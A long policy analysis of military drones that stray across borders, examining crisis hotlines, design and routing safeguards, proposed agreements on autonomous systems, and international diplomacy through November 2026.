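The owner of a lost drone often doesn't know that the drone has strayed, and on a night of mass attacks could say only that it has many drones in the air. The most useful call often comes from a third country whose radar has detected the drone.

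Civil controllers seldom know where military drones are, but they can help to prevent the worst mistake, firing on an airliner. The 1985 agreement between Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk served that purpose after KAL 007. NATO and Russia began a more ambitious effort in December 2011, when centres in Norway, Poland and Turkey started exchanging aircraft tracks with Russian centres, including one in Kaliningrad, mainly to spot hijacked airliners. The exchange ended after NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia over Crimea in 2014.

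### From teleprinters to duty officers

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy's advisers in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teleprinter, and the link opened on 30 August. It carried only text, which gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think.

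The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty on 8 June, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The Soviets could also check the message, because their ships were shadowing the American fleet and could watch where the aircraft went.

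In 1987 the superpowers also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where officials exchange routine notices of missile launches around the clock. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Russian military kept sharing launch information through such centers during its invasion of Ukraine. Routine probably helped, since nobody had to make a political decision before sending each notice.

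The hotline between Washington and Moscow was 20 years old when a Soviet fighter shot down KAL 007. It could not have saved the airliner, because Washington did not know the plane was off course.

### What Belarus told Poland and Lithuania

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Belarus warned Poland and Lithuania that drones were heading their way. The chief of its general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said duty air defence crews had exchanged radar information with their Polish and Lithuanian counterparts over existing channels, according to the Beshenkovichi District Executive Committee's *Belarus notifies Poland, Lithuania about incoming drones this night* (2025). He added that Belarus had shot down some of the stray drones over its territory.

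Muraveiko said the exchange ran from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m., which is 10 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Poland, based on the time zone given in TASS's *Belarus’ air defenses shot down some UAVs that strayed into its airspace*. The first drone entered Poland at about 11:30 p.m., so Polish officers may have had up to an hour and a half of notice. But drones kept crossing until about 6:30 a.m., more than three hours after the exchange ended.

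The Polish army chief, General Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed the warning and called it unexpected, because the two countries were in a dispute over their land border. "We did not reject it," he said, and Poland sent back data on objects flying towards Belarus. Muraveiko claimed that the warning had let Poland scramble its aircraft promptly, but Kukuła did not make that claim. Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones* (2025) reports that he gave much more credit to the F-35 fighters, whose sensors found objects that ground radars could not detect. The warning was probably useful, but nobody has published evidence that Poland would have missed a particular drone without it.

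Poland could use radar to check where the drones were, but not why they were there. Muraveiko blamed electronic jamming by both Russia and Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the same day that Polish and NATO air forces believed the drones "did not veer off course" (Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*). Poland accepted the positions Belarus reported but rejected its explanation.

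The harder objection is that Belarus may have helped to send the drones. Ukraine alleges that Russia uses relay stations in Belarus to guide drones and change their targets in flight (Furlong, *What Are The Relay Stations Stoking Belarus-Ukraine Tensions?*). Ukrainian officials said in September 2026 that the stations were working again after Minsk had switched them off in June (Korkmaz, 2026, *Belarus Likely Resumed Relaying Russian Drones*). The Ukrainian site InformNapalm goes further and says that Russia used the 2025 incursion to test, with Belarusian help, ways to cut off Western arms deliveries (TVP Info, *Drony nad Polską we wrześniu 2025 roku to rosyjsko-białoruski spisek*).

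If InformNapalm is right, the warning may have been a cover story, though the air defence crews who called Poland may have known nothing about a Russian plan. Either way, a correct drone position was useful to Poland. But a neighbour could report some drones and leave out others, so Poland would be unwise to stop looking in places where Belarus had reported nothing.

Belarus has a poor record on border incidents. In 2023 it notified Poland of a military exercise, during which, according to Poland, two Belarusian helicopters crossed the border. *Poland accuses Belarus of violating its airspace* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023) reports that Belarus called the accusation "far-fetched". In 2024 the head of Belarus's security service claimed to have stopped drone attacks from Lithuania, which Lithuania strongly denied (ABC News, *Belarus claims it prevented drone attacks from Lithuania. Vilnius rejects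 the allegations*).

Lithuania still uses its hotline with Belarus. Deputy defence minister Karolis Aleksa confirmed this in September 2025 but would not say whether the Belarusian information had been useful. LRT's *Lithuania confirms hotline with Belarus after Russian drone incursions into Poland* (2025) quotes him as saying that officials assess every piece of information they receive. Lithuania could be reluctant to say more because identifying the helpful warnings would reveal which drones its own radars had missed.

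At 10:47 p.m. on 10 November 2026, Belarus sent Lithuania another warning, over what the Lithuanian defence minister called a "technical channel". It reported that unidentified objects were flying towards Lithuania and that it was trying to neutralise them. The minister said the two air forces exchange such information regularly. Lithuanian radars found the objects and the authorities issued an alert, but the drones turned away, apparently towards Russia, according to Pozirk's *Belarus warned Lithuania of approaching drones, Lithuanian defense minister says* (2026).

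A different drone crossed from Belarus at about 1:20 a.m., more than two and a half hours after that call. Charter 97, a Belarusian opposition news site, reported that NATO fighters tried twice to shoot it down and failed. The drone then flew on to Latvia and Estonia. The 10:47 warning was accurate but did not cover this drone, so Lithuania had to detect it with its own radars.

### Calls that nobody took

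After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said a few days later that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

The refusal did not cause the shootdown, because it came afterward. An earlier call from Beijing might have mattered more. The balloon entered American airspace on 28 January, but China did not publicly say it was off course until 3 February, after the Pentagon had revealed its presence. If China had called before the balloon reached Alaska, its claim that wind had blown the balloon off course would have been much easier to believe, because a government planning to spy on Montana would have been unlikely to announce the balloon's approach.

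China's silence afterwards was also typical. Kurt Campbell, the senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that US hotline calls to China had rung in an empty room for hours. Austin had no substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister from November 2022 until April 2024. In November 2025 his successor, Pete Hegseth, said that he and China's minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems. These would join a series of channels that began with a presidential line in 1998 and a defence ministry line in 2008, so the problem has not been a lack of equipment.

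The two Koreas have a similar problem. North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering its hotlines with South Korea to make a point, for example when South Korea and the United States held summer exercises (Dominguez, *Pyongyang failing to answer military hotline amid tensions over US-South Korean exercise*). It has not answered the regular calls since April 2023. In June 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that all the emergency lines had been cut off (North Korea Times, *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*). That October, after mines had injured three of its soldiers, Seoul had to use a public statement to propose talks on exactly where the border runs (Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*).

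One hotline on the peninsula has worked better. The UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the 1953 armistice on the southern side, keeps a pink telephone in an office about 12 metres from North Korea. Yang, in *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command*, reported in 2020 that its staff tested the line with North Korean soldiers twice a day and that the two sides had exchanged 130 notifications by the end of 2019. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the UN Command also notifies the North Korean army before sending patrols into the shared Han River estuary. These messages are routine and concern minor matters, which is probably why North Korea is willing to receive them.

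### Drones over Korea without a hotline

On 10 January 2026 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over its territory. It said it had used electronic warfare equipment to bring one down near a border town. Newsday (2026) reports that South Korea quickly denied the accusation.

The denial was incomplete. A South Korean inquiry found that people linked to the country's intelligence service and military had launched the drones without government approval. On 6 April President Lee expressed regret for the "irresponsible and reckless actions of some individuals", according to The Star's *South Korea's Lee expresses regret to North Korea over drone incursion* (2026). Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called this "very fortunate and wise" (Fatimah, 2026, *North Korea welcomes Seoul regret over drones as 'wise'*). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pyongyang's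 Mixed Messages to Lee* notes that such praise is exceptionally rare and that the North returned to its usual hostility within days.

The two governments therefore settled a drone incident entirely through public statements. It took about 12 weeks, which was acceptable because the drones carried cameras and had hurt nobody. A working hotline would have been faster, but Lee's government would have given the same denial over it on the first day, because it had not yet found out who was responsible.

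A third party can help by establishing the facts. In December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed into the South, and the South sent aircraft north in reply. The UN Command investigated and found that both sides had broken the armistice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *North and South Korea broke armistice with drones* (2023). Bosack's *How the UN Command can help avert conflict with North Korea* (2026) argues for giving the command more of this work. Bosack is a senior official of the command's armistice commission, so he is hardly neutral, but a finding against both sides is more believable than one that clears an ally.

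### Reaching someone who can act

The United States and Russia ran the busiest hotline of this kind, to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Their air forces were bombing different targets there, and in October 2015 the two countries signed a memorandum on flight safety. It set up a telephone line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian air base in Syria, which officers often used several times a day.

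The worst failure came on 17 September 2016, when American and allied aircraft mistakenly bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, killing dozens. A Russian officer phoned to stop the attack, and the line worked. But according to the American inquiry, he asked for his usual contact, who was not there, and chose to wait instead of giving the message to whoever had answered. During the 27-minute delay, the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes. The Americans had also made an error earlier by giving the Russians the wrong location for the strikes.

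Allies make the same kind of mistake. On 29 July 2026 an American officer texted a South Korean army corps about a drone flight near the North Korean border. The official who received the text assumed the drone would fly low, replied that there was no restriction and told nobody else. Xinhua's *S. Korea-U.S. communication error leads to near-interception of U.S. drone* (2026) reports that the drone flew higher and South Korean air defences prepared to intercept it as an unknown object. The rules required a formal request to a higher command, and that request would have reached the people watching the radar.

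A more senior line is not necessarily better. On 1 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Russia opened a line between the American military headquarters for Europe, in Stuttgart, and the Russian defence ministry. Apart from tests, American officials had used it only once by late November, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. They did not use it after the explosion at Przewodów. They had little need to, because NATO had its own tracking data and Polish officials would not have believed a Russian denial.

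The day after a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper in March 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin phoned his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. The call let both sides state their positions privately, although they did not agree on what had happened. In 2026, Russia and Estonia conducted their public exchanges through their embassies. That channel is fast enough for delivering a protest, but far too slow for dealing with a drone still in flight.

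Even if a hotline reaches the right duty officer, that officer may be unable to explain a route that software chose. Shoker and colleagues suggest that militaries disclose known faults in their AI models beforehand, so that a later claim of malfunction is easier to believe. The same reasoning would apply to navigation software, though few militaries would want to publish faults that others could exploit to send their drones off course.

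### False messages and silence

A government can use a hotline to lie as easily as to warn. In October 2024, drones appeared over Pyongyang. PISM's *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy* says that the South Korean government of the time meant them to provoke an escalation that would justify martial law. If Seoul had called that week to say the drones had strayed, that would have been worse than not calling.

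Lying on a hotline can also hurt the state that lies. In February 2018 American officers in eastern Syria saw a force massing near a base that housed American troops and phoned their Russian counterparts. Jim Mattis, then the US defence secretary, later testified that the Russian command had assured the Americans that these were not its people. American aircraft and artillery then killed a large number of the attackers, including Russian mercenaries. By disowning the force, Russia had removed the main reason to spare it. A state that disowns a drone likewise makes it safer for others to shoot down, but losing a cheap drone is a much weaker deterrent to lying.

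A hostile neighbour could also abuse a hotline by reporting drones that did not exist, tiring out the other side's pilots. Defenders can usually check such reports with radar, but not always. On 9 and 10 September 2025, NATO fighters in the Baltic region took off four times to investigate objects that Lithuania's chief of defence said might have been weather or migrating birds.

Silence can also be useful to a state, because it avoids an admission and leaves the other side afraid of what may come next. China has another reason for silence. It wants American forces to stay away from its coast, and reliable hotlines would make it safer for them to come close. India evidently did not use its hotline to Pakistan's army on the evening of the BrahMos launch.

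A state loses more trust by ignoring a hotline call if it normally answers. Suppose a government starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a crossing was an accident. On a line with regular tests, the other state might fail to answer 5% of the time after an accident and 60% of the time after a deliberate crossing. Silence then cuts the odds to 0.75 to 1 (9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.60), and belief in an accident falls from 90% to 43%. On a line that hardly anyone answers, the figures might be 80% and 90%. Silence then leaves the odds at 8 to 1, and belief only falls to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a practical reason for testing a line twice a day, which is that silence is more informative when a state normally answers.

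## What new rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems would limit escalation?

Unlike hotlines, which are used after a drone has gone astray, rules on how militaries build, route and mark their drones could prevent some crossings and make others easier to explain. But most safeguards that activate when a drone loses track of its position would also activate when an enemy jams it, so a state at war has a strong reason to leave them out.

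### Rules for design and routing

| Rule | Fault it addresses | Cost in wartime | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Mistyped coordinates, careless routes | Almost none before launch, high in flight | Only the operator |
| Set behaviour when navigation or the radio link fails | Drift, jamming, lost links | High, unless a clock triggers it | Nobody outside, before a failure |
| Identification signal | Mistaken identity | Very high over enemy territory | Anyone with a receiver and a radar |
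| Marked wreckage | Doubt about whose machine it was | Low | Whoever finds it, if the mark survives |
| Route buffer near borders | Careless routes, small drift | Fewer ways to approach a target | The neighbour, by radar |
| Notice to neighbours | Short warning, false alarms | Leaks | The neighbour, by radar |
| Sharing flight data | Doubt about intent | Exposes routes and targets | The neighbour, against its own radar tracks |

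The last column matters most between rivals. CNAS advises them to limit agreements to what the other side can observe, such as a craft's position, speed, markings and broadcasts. Outsiders cannot readily tell what a craft will do if attacked, or even which state controls it.

A geofence works best before launch. Planning software that rejected any route within 10 kilometres of Estonia would catch most mistyped coordinates that put a waypoint there, as well as a last leg drawn on the wrong side of the border. It would probably have prevented some of the brief crossings Estonia counted. A geofence is much less useful in flight because it relies on the drone's estimated position. If spoofing shifts that estimate by 50 kilometres, the fence will be off by the same distance.

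Defenders could also exploit a geofence that crashed drones at the border. Russian crews at Ust-Luga could broadcast a false position inside Estonia, and every drone that accepted it would crash. Something similar may already have happened to commercial drones. In 2016, the phones of drivers near the Kremlin showed them at Vnukovo airport. A popular explanation was that the false signal was meant to stop commercial drones, many of which have software that blocks flights near airports.

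The same problem affects any rule that requires a drone to come down or return home when it loses satellite signals. This is a sensible precaution for a patrol drone in peacetime, but it would let an enemy stop any strike drone by jamming those signals.

A timer that stops the engine is harder to attack, provided it does not take its time from satellites. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 800 kilometres in 5 hours and 20 minutes, so if its engine stopped ten minutes later, it could fly at most 25 kilometres past a missed target in still air. Against a steady headwind of 15 kilometres an hour, it would come down almost 60 kilometres short. Allowing 36 minutes instead of ten would make up for the headwind, but in still air the drone could then fly 89 kilometres too far. Planners could narrow the margin with a weather forecast, but a drone that lost its way early could still fly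 off course for hours.

It would be better to use the clock to disarm the warhead. A drone still flying an hour after it should have arrived has almost certainly missed, so its operator would lose very little by making it harmless. The drones that fell near Kouvola in Finland and at Rõuge in Estonia still carried explosives when people found them. Outsiders could not check the disarming mechanism before launch, but they could examine the wreckage afterward.

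Orders that expire at a set time could also help to end a war, by limiting how long a machine can go on fighting. Horowitz and the CNAS analyst Paul Scharre point out in *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) that militaries give machines autonomy partly so that they can keep operating without a radio link, but without that link nobody can recall them if leaders agree to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815 after their governments had signed a peace treaty.

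Route buffers add little distance. Moving the middle of a 150-kilometre leg 25 kilometres away from a border adds about 8 kilometres (2 × √(75² + 25²) − 150), or three minutes of flight. The bigger drawback is that Russia could move air defences elsewhere from any strip that Ukrainian drones never used. A 25-kilometre buffer would be wide enough for ordinary inertial drift over such a leg, but not for a false position 50 kilometres off. A buffer also cannot be wider than the distance from the target to the border, which leaves little room around Ust-Luga.

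An identification signal would help a fighter pilot distinguish a lost drone from a light aircraft with a dead radio. Airliners and large ships already broadcast their identity and position, but a strike drone that did so would reveal its location to Russian air defences. Military aircraft use transponders that reply only to coded queries from friendly forces. Ukraine could give neighbouring countries the codes for its drones, but the system would work only until Russia recovered a working transponder from a wreck.

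Marks on wreckage are cheaper. A serial number stamped on several metal parts might have settled who owned the drone that hit Auvere, whose origin prosecutors could not establish. The objection is that serial numbers reveal production. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank output from them far more accurately than spies did. If a state numbers its drones in order, and an enemy collects *k* wrecks of which the highest number is *m*, the total is roughly

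N ≈ m + m/k − 1

If drones carried sequential serial numbers, an adversary could use wrecks to estimate how many had been built. For example, if the highest number among fifty wrecks were 4,900, the estimate would be about 4,997. Random numbers, matched to a list that only the owner holds, would prevent this. But a mark shows who built a drone, not who launched it. Latvia at first could not rule out that Russia had flown captured Ukrainian drones into Rēzekne, and a mark would not have settled that question.

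A state can warn neighbouring countries of a drone attack without giving it away if the warning comes late enough. Drones heading for the Gulf of Finland spend hours over Russia, so Russian radars have probably found them by the time they approach Estonia. A message from Kyiv to Tallinn an hour before then would reveal little. The message would hurt Estonia more than Ukraine, because Moscow already accuses Estonia of opening its airspace and would call regular messages from Kyiv proof that the two were planning the attacks together.

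Flight data could do more to settle doubts about intent if the neighbour trusted it. To make stored routes harder to forge, a state could send its neighbour a hash of every route file before each attack. A hash is a short string computed from the file. It does not disclose the route, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash. After a crossing, the operator would release that one drone's file, and the neighbour would check it against the hash and compare the route with its own radar track. The state could include dummy hashes to hide the size of the attack. A state planning a probe could still prepare a false file, but it would have to choose its cover story before launch and then make the drone's flight fit it.

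Better navigation is the one safeguard that a military at war would want anyway. A receiver that rejects false signals, or a cheap camera that recognises a coastline, makes a Ukrainian drone more likely to hit an oil port and less likely to hit Estonia. Governments that support Ukraine would probably reduce stray drones faster by supplying this equipment than by asking for any of the restrictions in the table.

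### The autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 agreement and partly on prize law, the rules European states developed for capturing ships in wartime. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) spent long periods beyond the reach of orders, so states decided in advance which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how captors should treat crews. An autonomous machine with no radio link is similarly beyond the reach of orders.

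A human captain could act sensibly on an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand such broad guidance. Current language models handle broad instructions fairly well, but the judgement still applies to a drone whose software only follows a stored route.

An agreement on autonomous craft would set rules for how they behave when they meet other forces, and provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and a channel for questions. It need not be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre count crossing into another state's territory among the acts that can raise tension without a shot being fired, so the agreement would cover unintended crossings. They stress that the other side can watch how a machine behaves even though it cannot read the code, which makes rules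 on behaviour easier to check than limits on software.

Ideally, a state that broke the rules would hurt itself. If an army fakes surrenders, for example, the enemy soon stops accepting real ones. Similarly, a government that lies about a deliberate probe should have trouble convincing others that a genuine stray was an accident. But that penalty comes later, and a government that expects few genuine strays, or doesn't care what its neighbours think, may not mind it.

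A state could announce how its machines will behave even without an agreement. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a state declaring that its autonomous ships or aircraft will fire back if someone fires on them. If every state adopted this rule and none of their machines fired first, no exchange would begin.

This holds only if the sensors are nearly perfect. If a machine mistakes something harmless, such as a flare, for an attack once in 10,000 encounters, the chance of at least one wrong shot over 5,000 encounters is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The rule also becomes dangerous once a machine has crossed a border. An armed drone that strayed into Estonia and fired back at a Romanian fighter would be attacking a pilot lawfully defending Estonian airspace. The declaration would need an exception for foreign territory, and a lost drone could not determine when the exception applied.

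Another idea is to use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a machine is. This suits accidental crossings poorly, because a neighbouring state more urgently needs to know whether the machine is lost. Horowitz and Scharre also concede that a state would need strong reasons to signal truthfully and that the categories of autonomy are unclear, and operators have sometimes misunderstood the settings of their own systems.

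States could also declare certain areas off limits to autonomous systems. Most governments would hesitate to do this where borders are in dispute, because staying away might look like giving up a claim. This objection would probably rule out such zones off the coast of Taiwan. Borders around the Gulf of Finland are mostly clear, but the war in Ukraine makes it difficult to establish them there.

Horowitz and Scharre also describe how such rules collapse. Prize law required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire. In the First World War, governments abandoned the rule because submarines were so effective without it. A rule on long-range strike drones could fail for the same reason. These drones are among Ukraine's best means of hitting Russian oil exports, so Ukraine would be unlikely to accept a rule that greatly reduced their effectiveness.

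### The CNAS proposals and the exercise that tested them

CNAS's 2024 study proposes a sequence of steps for the United States and China. The United States, together with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, would first declare that it will apply existing agreements, including the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), to uncrewed craft. It would then seek small amendments through its existing maritime talks with China, followed by a fuller agreement. That agreement would set radio frequencies for communication between uncrewed craft and crewed ships, forbid interfering with the other side's navigation sensors or control links, and ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

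In the CNAS study, Shugart also suggests a procedure for telling the other side when a craft has "gone rogue" and no longer responds to its operators. Of the study's proposals, this one would help most with strays. It suits a patrol drone whose crew can see that the link has failed and knows the drone's last position. It would not have helped with most of the Baltic strays, whose operators probably had no link to them.

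Either side could suspend the measures or exempt its uncrewed craft at any time, except from the ban on nuclear weapons. This loophole could make the measures ineffective, but a state would have to announce that it was using it. A Chinese notice that the rules no longer applied near Taiwan, for example, would be a useful warning.

CNAS tried out the proposals at a 2023 workshop in Washington, using a scenario exercise designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account by a participant from Founders Pledge, the charity that helped fund the project, describes the scenario. In 2030, China is holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides have large numbers of autonomous craft in the area. The participants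 split into groups, and each group had to imagine how the crisis would unfold with a different set of measures already in force.

According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart argued that Washington would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to follow them anyway, and compared the rules to careful driving, which lowers your risk of a crash even when others are reckless. But Shugart also wrote that the scenario exercises suggested the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis.

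In a crisis, both governments might deliberately ignore the rules. Because people care less about losing a machine than a crew, a government could harass or shoot down an uncrewed craft to show resolve without killing anyone. CNAS calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A rule that protected uncrewed craft as fully as crewed ones would remove that option, and a government might then have to choose between backing down and threatening sailors.

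The two conclusions are compatible if the rules are meant for times without a crisis, when they might prevent the accident that starts one. The exercise is weak evidence for either, because it was a single workshop in which invited experts imagined outcomes instead of playing against opponents. Founders Pledge's list of participants also leans heavily towards American officials, officers and analysts. One participant remarked that the group had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than had ever been spent on it before.

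The scenario also began with a deliberate confrontation. Rules on loss of control and prompt explanation should work better when a stray system hits a town while tensions are low, because neither government has yet decided to frighten the other.

### What the UN institute adds

UNIDIR has looked for measures that many states could accept. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) writes that a navigation failure could have far graver consequences than a mistake in mission planning, for example if a drone accidentally entered a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. Puscas argues that confidence-building measures are hard to verify because they are voluntary, but that states have sometimes joined them for the same reason.

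The 2024 follow-up, Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, lists narrow and broad measures for governments to react to, and states that they are not UNIDIR's own position. It cites a precedent from 2013, when members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed to share lists of the terms they use about cybersecurity. A similar exercise for drones would be modest but useful. If one air force says it has "lost control" of a drone when the radio link drops, and another says so only when the drone leaves its route, a warning between them could easily mislead.

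The 2024 paper also found that governments with opposing views on a treaty often supported confidence-building measures. Russia, Turkey and Britain all spoke well of them in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Many states that want a treaty, including the Non-Aligned Movement, insisted that such measures must not replace one. Their suspicion is understandable, since governments that oppose binding rules can easily support voluntary measures instead.

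### Why states might refuse

Secrecy is the most obvious reason states might not share ways to prevent strays. Horowitz and Scharre warn that if states share good methods for finding faults in testing, their rivals will build weapons that work better. A Russian drone that navigates well is less likely to fall on Galați and more likely to hit the Ukrainian port across the river, so Romania might welcome the improvement but Ukraine would not.

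Some governments also benefit from doubt, as China does when uncertainty keeps American forces away from its coast. A state that probes its neighbours needs others to believe its incursions could be accidents, so any rule that made real accidents easy to identify would hurt it.

Predictable machines can be manipulated, even when the states operating them act honestly. If everyone knows that an uncrewed boat turns away when another vessel comes within 500 metres, a few fishing boats could herd it into a neighbour's territorial sea. A rival could also provoke a machine to learn how its software reacts, as CNAS notes. Publishing only the rules needed for safety would reduce the risk of such provocation, but not the risk of herding.

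The parties can enforce such an agreement only by responding in kind. CNAS warns that in a crisis a violation could serve as an excuse to escalate. Its most instructive example is the India-China border, where agreements restricted military deployments and the use of firearms. They did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the troops fought mostly with fists and clubs. Since then both sides have regularly broken the agreements, and some Indians regard them as nearly meaningless. Even an agreement without enforcement can evidently save lives the first time it seriously fails, which is a reasonable argument for having one before a stray system first kills someone.

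Many armed groups now fly drones and would not sign an agreement between states, but the agreement would still help a state's neighbours. If the state marked all its drones and usually answered questions about them, an unmarked wreck near its border would more probably belong to someone else. That inference would fail if the state used unmarked drones for its own probes or gave them to an armed group. The agreement could hold members responsible for drones they supply, but proving that a state supplied a drone might take longer than the crisis lasts.

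These objections are much weaker between friendly states. Ukraine and the Baltic states could agree on route buffers, serial numbers, hashes and compensation without asking Moscow, and neither side would gain from cheating. The agreement would shorten the time needed to identify whose drone has killed someone and give Baltic governments an answer to voters who ask what Ukraine has promised, though it would not restrain Russia. Moscow would call it collusion, so the text would need to say plainly that it permits no flights through Baltic airspace.

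### Diplomacy up to November 2026

Official talks have concentrated on questions other than unintended border crossings. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more consultations on autonomous weapons. Later that month it voted 159 to 2 for a resolution on AI in the military domain. Russia opposed both. When a General Assembly committee voted on autonomous weapons again in November 2025, the United States also voted against.

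American support for voluntary rules has weakened too. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. More than 60 states had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 document, and doubts whether there will be another summit.

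The list of signatories to the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, has since grown to 45 states. Finland, Romania and Ukraine have signed, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Russia have not. The signatories therefore include Ukraine, which launched most of the known Baltic strays, but no state on either side of the border those drones crossed.

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement has a similar aim to CNAS's proposal to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, but it does not cover what drones may do near a border.

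The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the Geneva talks take place, held its review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of the year, but in March the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, expected to miss that deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the draft text by August.

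The conference decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the delegates instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC (2026)), and its president made this argument to the UN Security Council on 24 November.

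Even a binding text based on the current draft would do little about systems that stray across borders, because the draft deals with the choice of targets and hardly touches navigation. The two years of drafting offer a chance to address the problem, since the expert group has discussed confidence-building measures before and the governments that blocked a treaty object mainly to binding rules. A voluntary annex on loss-of-control notices and marked wreckage would require much less of Washington and Moscow than a ban. It would still depend on Russia being willing to tell its neighbours when it lost a drone.
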